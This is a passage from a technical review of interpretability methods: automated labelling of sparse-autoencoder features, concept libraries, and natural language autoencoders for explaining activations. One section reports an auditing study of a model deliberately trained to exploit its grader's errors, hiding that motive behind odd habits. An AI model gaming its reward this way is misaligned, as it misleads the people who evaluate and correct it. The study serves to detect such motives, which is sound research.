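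People's brain responses to images are similar enough to translate from one person to another without any shared examples. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of different photographs. They represented each person's responses as vectors and searched for rotations that lined up one person's vectors with another's. They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method picked out another person's response to the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by guessing. Learning the rotations from shared photographs raised this only to about 88%.

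Translating through a network's representation instead was right 35–48% of the time. This method was also much worse at recognising one person's repeated responses to the same photograph, so the result doesn't prove that people are more like one another than like networks. But the method preserved the overall pattern of similarities between photographs at least as well. That would make sense if people and networks, like vision and language models, agree more about broad categories than about details.

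*The Platonic Brain* (2026) raises a further problem for comparisons that use electrical recordings from the scalp. It argues that before researchers treat a growing similarity between networks and brains as convergence, they need to check whether separately trained models of those recordings become more alike as they improve.

All these comparisons with people concern vision, where a network and a person can look at the same picture. Abstract concepts are harder to compare. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to convey in an image. They accept that two models can't converge if they have access to fundamentally different information.

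## Naming and checking concepts by machine

Even if a network and a person share a concept, the person still has to find which of the network's features corresponds to it. A large dictionary can have millions of features, too many for people to read, so researchers have language models describe them and then test the descriptions. What to test depends on what "interpretable" means. Under the most useful definition, a feature is interpretable if someone who has read its description can predict how it will behave.

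Suppose a feature in a language model is active on passages about evicting tenants. A good description should let its reader

- predict whether the feature is active on a new passage,
- tell evictions from near neighbours, such as rent increases and wills,
- predict how the model's output changes if someone strengthens the feature or switches it off.

A description can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. "Legal language" would correctly predict the feature's activity on most passages, because most have nothing to do with the law and don't activate it. But it would not help distinguish an eviction notice from a will.

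### Automated labelling step by step

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, pioneered the usual procedure, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. It works the same way for SAE features:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and collect passages that activate the feature.
2. Show some of them to a language model, with the active words marked, and ask what they have in common.
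3. Give the description to a language model acting as a judge, have it predict the feature's behaviour on other passages, and compare the predictions with the truth.

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation, in which the judge guesses how strongly the neuron is active on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. For the eviction feature, one sentence might go like this:

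| | The | landlord | may | evict | the | tenant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | |
| Guess from "evicting tenants" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Guess from "legal language" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.88 |

The vague description does nearly as well as the precise one, because in this sentence every legal word is also about eviction.

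In a summary reposted under the same title by AI Singapore (2024), the team acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored badly and that even GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough for large dictionaries. They collected activations over 10 million tokens and, for each feature, gave 40 short passages to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They estimate that describing a million features this way costs about $200. The descriptions scored about as well as human-written ones.

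When the team showed only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the descriptions were specific but missed the weaker cases. Showing passages from the whole range of activation strengths improved coverage, but some descriptions were too broad to be useful.

Paulo and colleagues also argue that simulation tests the wrong thing. Researchers usually run it only on passages that activate the feature, although a typical SAE feature is inactive more than 99.99% of the time. A description should mainly help its reader tell active passages from inactive ones. In their detection test, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether it activates the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate it. The team compared these scores with people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted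 particular passages:

| Method | What the judge does | Cost of scoring 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses the activation on every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the right words are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Decides whether the passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compares the description and the passage as vectors | $50 | 0.32 |

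Fuzzing is cheaper than simulation, and its scores match human judgments at least as well. Checking a million descriptions by detection would still cost nearly 30 times as much as writing them.

### How a vague label scores well

Detection is only as demanding as the inactive passages in the test. Suppose the test for the eviction feature has 50 passages that activate it and 50 random ones, of which one happens to concern the law. The table compares the two descriptions on this test and on a harder one, where other legal passages replace the random ones:

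| | "Legal language" | "Evicting tenants" |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 50 active passages | 50 | 48 |
| Right about the 50 random passages | 49 | 50 |
| Score with random passages | 99% | 98% |
| Right about 50 other legal passages | 0 | 49 |
| Score with other legal passages | 50% | 97% |

The vague description does well on the easy test but no better than guessing on the hard one. In practice, it would mislead people more often than its 50% score implies. If 200 of 10,000 passages concern the law and only one concerns an eviction, someone relying on "legal language" would expect the feature to be active on all 200 and be right about one.

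Many published scores come from the easy kind of test. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 50 active and 50 random passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that how to select inactive examples needs more work.

Another way to expose a vague description is to write passages that fit it and check whether they activate the feature. Most passages written to fit "legal language" would not be about evictions, so they would not activate the eviction feature. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports a test of this kind on ten SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, using passages from the AxBench collection. Some passages fitted a feature's automatic label, such as "references to JSON objects" (a format for storing data), while others were near misses, such as code that handles data without mentioning JSON. A passage that fitted the label activated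 the feature more strongly than a near miss only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A direction built specifically for each label ranked the fitting passage higher 86% of the time, so the model's activations did contain the distinction. These figures are rough because there were only two to eight near misses per label, but they suggest that some automatic labels describe something other than what the feature detects.

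### Predicting what a feature does

Some features are easier to understand by their effects than by the passages that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, but those places have little else in common, and its description scored only 0.6 on detection.

For such features, the team wrote descriptions from the effects and scored them by changing the feature while the model was writing. The score is

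S = average of [ log P(description | text written with the feature changed) − log P(description | text written normally) ]

where P is the probability that a judge gives to the description after reading the text. If the change makes the description eight times as probable, S is log 8, or about 2.1. The changes being compared must be equally strong, because a strong enough push makes any model repeat the same few words, which is easy to describe.

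Features from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones, and many features with poor detection or fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. A low score on these standard tests may therefore mean that the labelling model looked at what activates the feature when it should have looked at the feature's effects.

Conversely, descriptions written from a feature's inputs can fail to predict its effects. Balasubramanian and Feizi strengthened the ten labelled features and had a judge rate whether the model's answers fitted the label, still addressed the question and read fluently. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, the features averaged 0.02, and only the JSON feature ever scored above zero. The specially built directions averaged only 0.20, so steering a model this way is hard with any method. Still, strengthening the feature labelled "mathematical symbols" did not produce the sensible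 mathematical text that its label might lead someone to expect.

### Names from a shared space of pictures and words

For images, a machine can name features without writing descriptions at all. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions to represent both as vectors in one space, with each picture close to its caption. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP's picture vectors, which gives every feature a direction *d* in the same space. They then took the 20,000 most common English words and named each feature after the nearest one:

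name = the word *v* with the highest cos(*d*, *T*(*v*))

where *T*(*v*) is CLIP's vector for the word and cos is the cosine similarity. This produced names such as "striped", "turquoise" and "asleep". The pictures that most strongly activated "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species, even in collections that the SAE had not been trained on.

People judged the features to be more consistent than CLIP's neurons, and the names to be more accurate than those an earlier method gave the neurons. Both consistency and accuracy fell as the similarity between a feature and its nearest word fell, so low similarity can help identify bad names. The names agreed only modestly with existing human labels. On a set of scenes with human-labelled attributes, the overlap (attributes on both lists divided by attributes on either) was 18%, compared with 22% when CLIP searched for the attributes directly.

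The method gives each feature the nearest word in its vocabulary, even when the right word is missing. The SAE had separate features for arch bridges and suspension bridges, and the method called both "bridges". Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary fixed this. When the team instead removed the word for bridges, the features became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a famous bridge of the matching kind. In the same way, two kinds of "tree" became "ornaments" and "branches". These associations are understandable, but someone who read "lisbon" would expect a feature for the city rather than for a type of bridge. *Discover-then-name* (Mahajan, 2026) presents the vocabulary as a way to control how detailed the names are, and it does provide that control if someone notices which words are missing.

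Rao and colleagues used the named features as a concept bottleneck and classified 72.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on CLIP's original activations. This does not test the names, because shuffling them would leave the accuracy unchanged. A more relevant experiment used bird photographs. In the training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the classifier learned to depend on the background. Keeping only bird-related concepts raised its accuracy on land birds over water from 71% to 87%, and on water birds over land from 58% to 71%. Making this correction requires knowing which concepts are about birds, which people can learn from good names.

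### Agents that test their own descriptions

A description of a feature written in one attempt can easily miss something that a simple experiment would reveal. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that runs such experiments. For each description, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the network. It then ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection and the difference in activation between the two groups. It also revises the descriptions to fix their weaknesses.

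One feature's first label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the label became "informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". The original label had omitted that the passages were in French. Another feature had two possible descriptions, one about code and equations and the other about medical research. Neither proved better, so the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

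A revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the process, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they seem, because each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If an original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than the revision from any single round. The French example is more persuasive than the averages, since anyone can check whether the passages are in French.

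The agent can also search for features, but it needs prompts that somebody has already sorted into groups, such as Spanish and other languages. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent, HARP, does without a trained dictionary. It has a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the surrounding text. Given an activation but not the text that produced it, HARP proceeds as follows:

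1. Retrieve the most similar activations and read their texts.
2. Guess a theme that many of them share, and average their activations to get a direction *u* of length 1.
3. Remove that direction from the original activation *a*, leaving *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*.
4. Search again with what is left. If the theme has disappeared from the results, keep the concept and look for the next one.

In the toy layer, the zebra's activation is (3, 6), and removing the "striped" direction leaves (−1.5, 1.5). Removing it from the plain horse's activation, (1, 4), leaves the same point, so the next search would find horses.

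To compare methods, the researchers averaged the activations over each of a set of texts, which were summaries of bills in the US Congress and short Wikipedia passages, and used each method to list five concepts. A language model then judged coverage, which is how many of the text's main concepts the list includes, and importance, which is how much each listed concept matters to the text. If a bill deals with fishing quotas, harbour taxes and pollution, a list that mentions fishing and taxes covers two of the three. The concept "government" would be true of the bill but not very important. Repeated concepts received no credit for importance.

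HARP's coverage was 1.9 times that of an SAE and 1.6 times that of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. HARP also scored higher on importance for both kinds of text, whether the judge compared the lists with the text or with concepts that people had written down. The SAE scored lower partly because its ready-made labels were often vague, so the comparison reflects the labelling as much as the features. The oracle did best in a test with known answers, where models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. It named the word or something closely related 80% of the time, compared with 73% for HARP and 51% for the SAE.

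Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained methods don't yet reveal more than a search of their training data would. This conclusion seems fair for the tasks they tried, which mostly involve identifying what a text is about. They accept that HARP can't find concepts that a network represents non-linearly or builds up over several layers.

HARP also relies on human judgment, even though nobody labelled an activation. People decided what kind of concept it should look for by giving it examples, including "Law and Crime", "Education" and "Castles", and instructing it to describe its findings at that level of generality. The researchers noticed that the search was failing on the Congress bills because the database contained too few legal texts, so they added some.

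### High scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They used automated labelling to describe and score 100 features from each SAE. In many cases, particularly with the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

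The test is still informative, because descriptions did no better than chance in a further control, where the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. In an ordinary random network, a word always starts from the same vector, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a feature for that word. Such features, including one that was active on "papers" and another on "trainers", are easy to describe, and the descriptions are often right. A high score can therefore show that a feature is readable, but not that the network learned it.

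Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, a difference that the average score does not show.

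The labelling model can misdescribe even a feature that responds to a single word. A feature in one random network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

The best of the partly random SAEs from Korznikov and colleagues also scored almost as well as a fully trained one. But when random weights fixed which inputs activated each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Automated scores can therefore detect severe damage to an SAE but not moderate damage. Comparing a score with that of a random control makes it more informative. Checking whether a feature reappears in a second run also helps, because the features of a random GPT-2 hardly ever did.

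### Whether a language model can check its own work

In both experiments, the same language model wrote the descriptions and judged them. That model and the networks it described all learned from human text, so the process might be circular.

The network's activations determine the right answers, so using one model to judge another's descriptions isn't entirely circular. If a labelling model's description omits that a feature responds only to French, the judge will make wrong predictions and the score will fall. A mistake shared by the labelling model and the judge can survive only if the test passages don't expose it, which is another reason to include near neighbours. This is also a weakness of agents that write their own tests, because an agent won't include a will, for example, if it hasn't identified wills as a possible confusion.

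Shared assumptions are a more serious problem when the network has them too. Suppose a network has learned to associate nurses with women, and one of its features is active on "she", "her" and "nurse". A labelling model with the same association might describe the feature as "women". A judge with that association would correctly predict that the feature is active on passages about nurses, so the description would score well while hiding the stereotype an investigator would want to find. A person without the association would notice that the feature was also active on a passage about a male nurse, and that "women" was therefore the wrong name.

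The judge may also apply a description in a way that people wouldn't. Two copies of one model could apply "formal expressions" to the same passages even if a human reader couldn't tell which passages it covers. The score would then measure only how well one copy can use the other's descriptions. Using a different model as the judge helps a little. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama and Claude gave similar ranges of detection and fuzzing scores to the same descriptions, but both models were trained on human text and may share many assumptions. The correlation of 0.69 with human ratings is better evidence that the scores reflect what people understand. But the raters judged whether a description fitted a passage they were shown, which is easier than predicting what the feature will do on a new one.

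Automated labelling moves most of the human work to an earlier stage. People wrote the text from which the labelling model learned what "eviction" means, and the captions from which CLIP learned what "asleep" looks like. They also chose the vocabulary, the example concepts and the tests. They did most of this once, for all features, so describing one more feature takes almost no extra work. But none of those people had seen that feature, and we can't tell from their work whether its description will make sense to a reader.

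Checking whether the descriptions are good requires asking people, but not about every feature. If people examined 100 descriptions chosen at random and found 90 of them good, the share of good descriptions in the whole dictionary would probably be between about 83% and 94%, whether it had ten thousand features or a million. This is enough to decide whether a labelling method is generally reliable, but not enough to trust a particular description. If 90% of a million descriptions were good, 100,000 would be bad, and the description of a feature for deception could be one of them.

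## Taking the concepts from language

Automated labels can go wrong because a method such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a feature first, and a language model then has to find words that fit it. The alternative is to search only among concepts that can be put into words, so that each one comes with a name. There are far too many of these concepts to test them all, so researchers have used unlabelled images, large collections of text and the network's own activations to narrow the search and provide evidence that the chosen words are accurate.

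### Proposals tested on unlabelled images

A language model can suggest concepts for telling zebras from horses, but the usual methods have to give it the names of the classes first. That is no help to a biologist with thousands of photographs of cells that nobody has sorted into types. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train a model to suggest useful concepts from the images alone:

1. Have a model that reads images and writes text describe each photograph in several different ways.
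2. Use CLIP to score how well each description matches its own photograph, compared with the others in a batch of 1,300.
3. Pair up descriptions of the same photograph that have very different scores, and train the model to favour the better one.
4. Repeat with the improved model, for ten rounds in all.

The score of description *c* for photograph *x* is

R(*c*, *x*) = log [ m(*c*, *x*) / Σ m(*c*, *x*′) ]

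where m is the strength of the match according to CLIP, and *x*′ runs over the whole batch, including *x*. With invented strengths for the four photographs of the toy layer, three descriptions of the zebra might compare as follows. The last column is the fraction inside the logarithm.

| Description | Zebra | Plain horse | Striped shirt | Plain shirt | Zebra's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A clear photograph" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
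| "An animal" | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| "An animal with stripes" | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 64% |

"A clear photograph" describes the zebra photograph, but it describes the other photographs equally well. When Xiang and colleagues removed the comparison with other photographs, the model produced generic concepts like this. When they instead removed the requirement to match the photograph, the concepts became much less useful, because the model got credit for distinctive concepts even when they were wrong.

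A concept can score well only if it varies within the collection. If every photograph showed a striped animal, "striped" would score nothing, even if it was very important to a network trained on a wider range of pictures. A concept that CLIP fails to recognise can't score well either.

The team trained the model only on unlabelled wildlife photographs and then used it unchanged on seven other collections. To test how informative the concepts were, they measured how well each image matched every concept in a list, then used class labels to train a simple classifier on those measurements. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly for five of the eight collections. The earlier methods used class names or labels to construct their concepts.

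| Collection | Best earlier concept method | Same model before training | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 73.9 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| Birds | 82.1 | 74.8 | 85.1 |
| Galaxies | 53.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 |
| Gravitational-wave recordings | 83.1 | 60.8 | 83.6 |
| CT scans of organs | 78.9 | 68.1 | 91.4 |

Training on plants and animals impressively improved the model's descriptions of CT scans, but accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts match their names. Schrodi and colleagues found that a classifier that can use hundreds of concepts at once does well even with random directions, and such a classifier uses a match with a phrase as just another number. The comparison by people is more relevant, though small. Ten volunteers compared the trained and untrained models' descriptions of 39 images and chose the trained model's as more informative 96% of the time.

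The best example of discovery comes from photographs of skin lesions. In one large collection, coloured calibration patches appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign". Without any information about the patches, the model proposed concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture". Filtering out the training images that matched these concepts removed 83% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the removed images contained one. Pasting patches onto malignant lesions that the classifier had got right caused errors in 75% of cases before this clean-up and still did so in 60% afterwards.

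Here *S²COPE* spares people from choosing concepts, supplying examples and naming the concepts, but they still have to do the checking. Labels for the patches were needed to select which groups of concepts to filter out. An advantage of having concepts in words is that a dermatologist could probably have selected the groups by reading the list, since a sticker is irrelevant to a diagnosis.

### A library built from text

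For a language model, one could collect the concepts that its training text is about. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this at the company Guide Labs. Their library, Atlas, came before the model that uses it:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them a paragraph or so long.
2. Have a language model tag each passage with short phrases of its own choosing. One passage about a Pokémon game got "video-games", "how-to", "neutral" and "streaks", among others. This produced about 14 million different tags.
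3. Turn the tags into vectors and sort them into 80,000 clusters with k-means, the algorithm that ACE uses on pieces of images. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up together.
4. Have a language model rate how well the tags in each cluster belong together, and discard the worst 17,000 or so clusters.
5. Have it name and describe each remaining cluster, then merge clusters that mean nearly the same thing.

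The resulting library has 33,732 concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical topics. The team wrote only about 126 of them in advance, covering tone, references to demographic groups and AI alignment. They then trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label 11 billion passages. Labelling these by hand, at a minute per passage, would have taken one person about 90,000 working years.

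These labels are rough. A language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present. Concepts from the original tags averaged 3.5, but those the smaller model assigned to new passages averaged 2.9.

People made fewer choices than with a hand-written list, but their choices affected every concept. They decided what the tags should cover (topic, purpose and tone), how similar two clusters had to be to merge, and which documents to include. Science accounts for 38% of the library because the documents contained a lot of it. The tags are also a language model's descriptions of each passage, which may differ from what another network uses to process it. A model tagging Othello game records as "black" and "white" might never produce the distinction between "my" stones and "yours" that the Othello network uses.

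### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster that means nothing. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues first listed the words most characteristic of each concept's passages, using

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)

which is how common a word *w* is in passages with concept *c*, divided by how common it is overall. If "tenant" is one word in 200 in passages about evictions and one in 20,000 elsewhere and overall, its lift is 100.

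Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts and had to name what the words had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, found 27% borderline and rejected 17% as incoherent. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
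|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first part of the study | 3.50 |
| Another concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The result is stronger evidence because the people wrote their names for these very lists, while Atlas took its names from the tags. Names based on tags would hardly fit the words of the passages so well if the clusters were arbitrary. But 34 concepts are only one in a thousand, and the first part of the study suggests that a fair number of the others are hard to recognise. The study tested whether names fit texts, and whether they also fit what happens inside a model depends on how that model uses the concepts.

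### A model with named and unnamed parts

Guide Labs trained its own language model, Steerling-8B, to use the library. Like the supervised concept bottlenecks described earlier, it makes its predictions through a layer of concepts, but it doesn't force everything through the named ones. Just before the model predicts a word, it splits its activation *h* into three parts:

*h* = named + unnamed + remainder

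The named part is a sum of directions, one for each concept in the library, each weighted by how strongly the model detects that concept. The unnamed part is a similar sum over a much larger set of concepts that the model learns for itself. The model includes this part because no list, however long, covers everything a language model needs. The remainder contains whatever neither part covers.

Four losses shape the parts during training. The first is the usual penalty for wrong predictions of the text. The second compares the detected concepts with the Atlas labels. Since a label applies to a whole passage and not to a particular word, the model combines its estimates for the separate tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

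P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π (1 − P(concept at token *t*))

If the estimates are 0.5 for two tokens and 0 for the rest, the result is 0.75. The third loss trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out, and the fourth penalises them for overlapping with the named ones. The team also switches off the remainder at random during training so that the model doesn't rely on it. To limit leakage, the team sometimes replaces the model's estimates of the named concepts with the Atlas labels.

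The score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so it splits into the same three parts. Researchers can therefore calculate how much "legal language" contributed to the score for "tenant", or add more of that concept's direction to *h* to make legal text more likely. As with HU-MCD, the contributions would add up exactly even if the concepts were meaningless, so the size of each part is what matters.

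Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 0.876 of the contributions in Steerling-8B. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it does not show how much of each prediction people could understand. If the named concepts contributed 2 units to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts made up only a quarter of the total. The share of the named concepts alone would be more useful for judging how far the model avoids human labelling, because people would still have to name the unnamed concepts, as they do with an SAE's features.

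Better evidence that the named directions fit their names comes from the words each direction makes more likely. A language model rated how well these words matched the concept's label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly optimize for this match, so it was not guaranteed.

Guide Labs says that all this reduces performance only slightly. It claims that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models also differ in their data and design. In smaller experiments, the company made a fairer comparison by training the same kinds of model with and without the concept layer. It concluded that the layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. This is plausible, because the layer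 makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. However, the uncertainty is large. For diffusion models such as Steerling-8B, the estimated lowest achievable loss with the concept layer is 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47.

The company also claims that its models become easier to understand as they grow. All four of its measures improved with computing power in the smaller experiments. In Steerling-8B, the contribution of concepts was somewhat lower than the trend predicted (0.876 instead of 0.915), and so was the match between directions and labels (3.77 instead of 3.87).

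### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A library requires training a new model, and its named concepts are fixed in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with the list and describe the activations of an existing model in ordinary sentences. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two modules that both start as copies of the model under study:

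- The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description *z* of a few hundred tokens.
- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It reads *z*, without seeing *h*, and returns a vector *r*(*z*).

Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²

over many activations. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a few paragraphs of text taking the place of the list of active features. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by small adjustments that reduce the error. The verbalizer can't, because one can't change a word by a small amount. Instead it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning.

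In the toy layer, the reconstructor could return the zebra's activation, (3, 6), from the description "a striped horse". "An animal" fits the plain horse equally well, so the best guess would be the point halfway between the two animals' activations, (2, 5), with a squared error of 2. If every description were just "animal" or "shirt", with no mention of stripes, the average squared error would be 2. The variance of the activations is 6.5, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would still be 1 − 2/6.5, or 0.69.

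The reconstruction error can be the same even if the descriptions are false or not in English. For example, the FVE would still be 0.69 if the verbalizer wrote "shirt" for animals and "animal" for shirts, provided the reconstructor had learned the same code.

The verbalizer's output stays in English mainly because of how training starts. A fresh copy of the model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, because it has never received one before. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts cut off at random points and asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the cutoff points, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this warm start, the FVE was 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far, then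 raised it to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE went up.

Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might represent. People gave Claude its instructions but didn't choose, illustrate or name any concepts.

### A reply in the wrong language

An NLA is most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, which suggested that the vodka wasn't the cause. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

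Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The model seemed to focus excessively on inferring the user's native language from slight cues. This suggested that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

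A list of concepts would probably not have helped here unless someone had already suspected that the model was guessing at native languages. The NLA suggested where to look but didn't prove the explanation, which the faulty data then confirmed.

Researchers also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden motive they already knew. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the errors of the system that graded it, which led to dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Another language model then had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded only 12–15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. SAEs had turned up features for individual habits, but not for the motive they shared.

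### Invented details

The descriptions also contain plainly false claims. In one experiment, Claude was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the poem would rhyme on "rabbit", but it also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the text. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

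Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that during training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as the FVE rose, while the quality of the writing declined. The descriptions did become more informative on tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context, though sometimes only slightly. In one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

The modules might have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions could still be false, because a code that used "shirt" to mean "animal" would also survive translation into French.

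### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Other researchers later tested directly how much the warm start matters by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tampering with Claude's summaries in different ways.

The first changes to the summaries were harmless. When every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the verbalizer learned to add the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it entirely before step 100 of about 780. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps. The length of a description is limited, so words that don't help the reconstructor waste space. An irrelevant obsession of Claude's would therefore probably not survive in the NLA.

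False summaries were another matter. The researchers told Claude to make statements that were related to each text but untrue, and compared the resulting NLA with a normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in the descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
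| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left the second NLA's claims almost entirely false. It also made the normal NLA's claims less truthful. So a high FVE is not evidence that a description is true, and the toy example of animals and shirts is plausible.

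There are two likely reasons. One is that a few true words can provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when told to invent things, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the summaries, which covers that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the falsehoods follow patterns. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from them.

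The test was limited because Qwen2.5-7B is small and rather old, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for the same model. NLAs on larger models make more accurate claims. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were supported, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. The Opus NLA's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, which is further evidence that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more accurate claims.

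A claim may be false of the text but true of the activation. The NLA's output included a rabbit at the end of the line about the carrot, when the text didn't yet contain one, but the model was apparently planning to write it. Counting such claims as errors would understate the NLA's accuracy. But this can hardly explain why more than 90% of the claims about Qwen failed, and it doesn't account for the white jacket.

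### Which claims to believe

Anthropic deals with this by reading the descriptions for their themes instead of trusting single claims, and by looking for independent confirmation. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 support reading for themes, although about a third of claims about the theme were still unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions for ten neighbouring tokens and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

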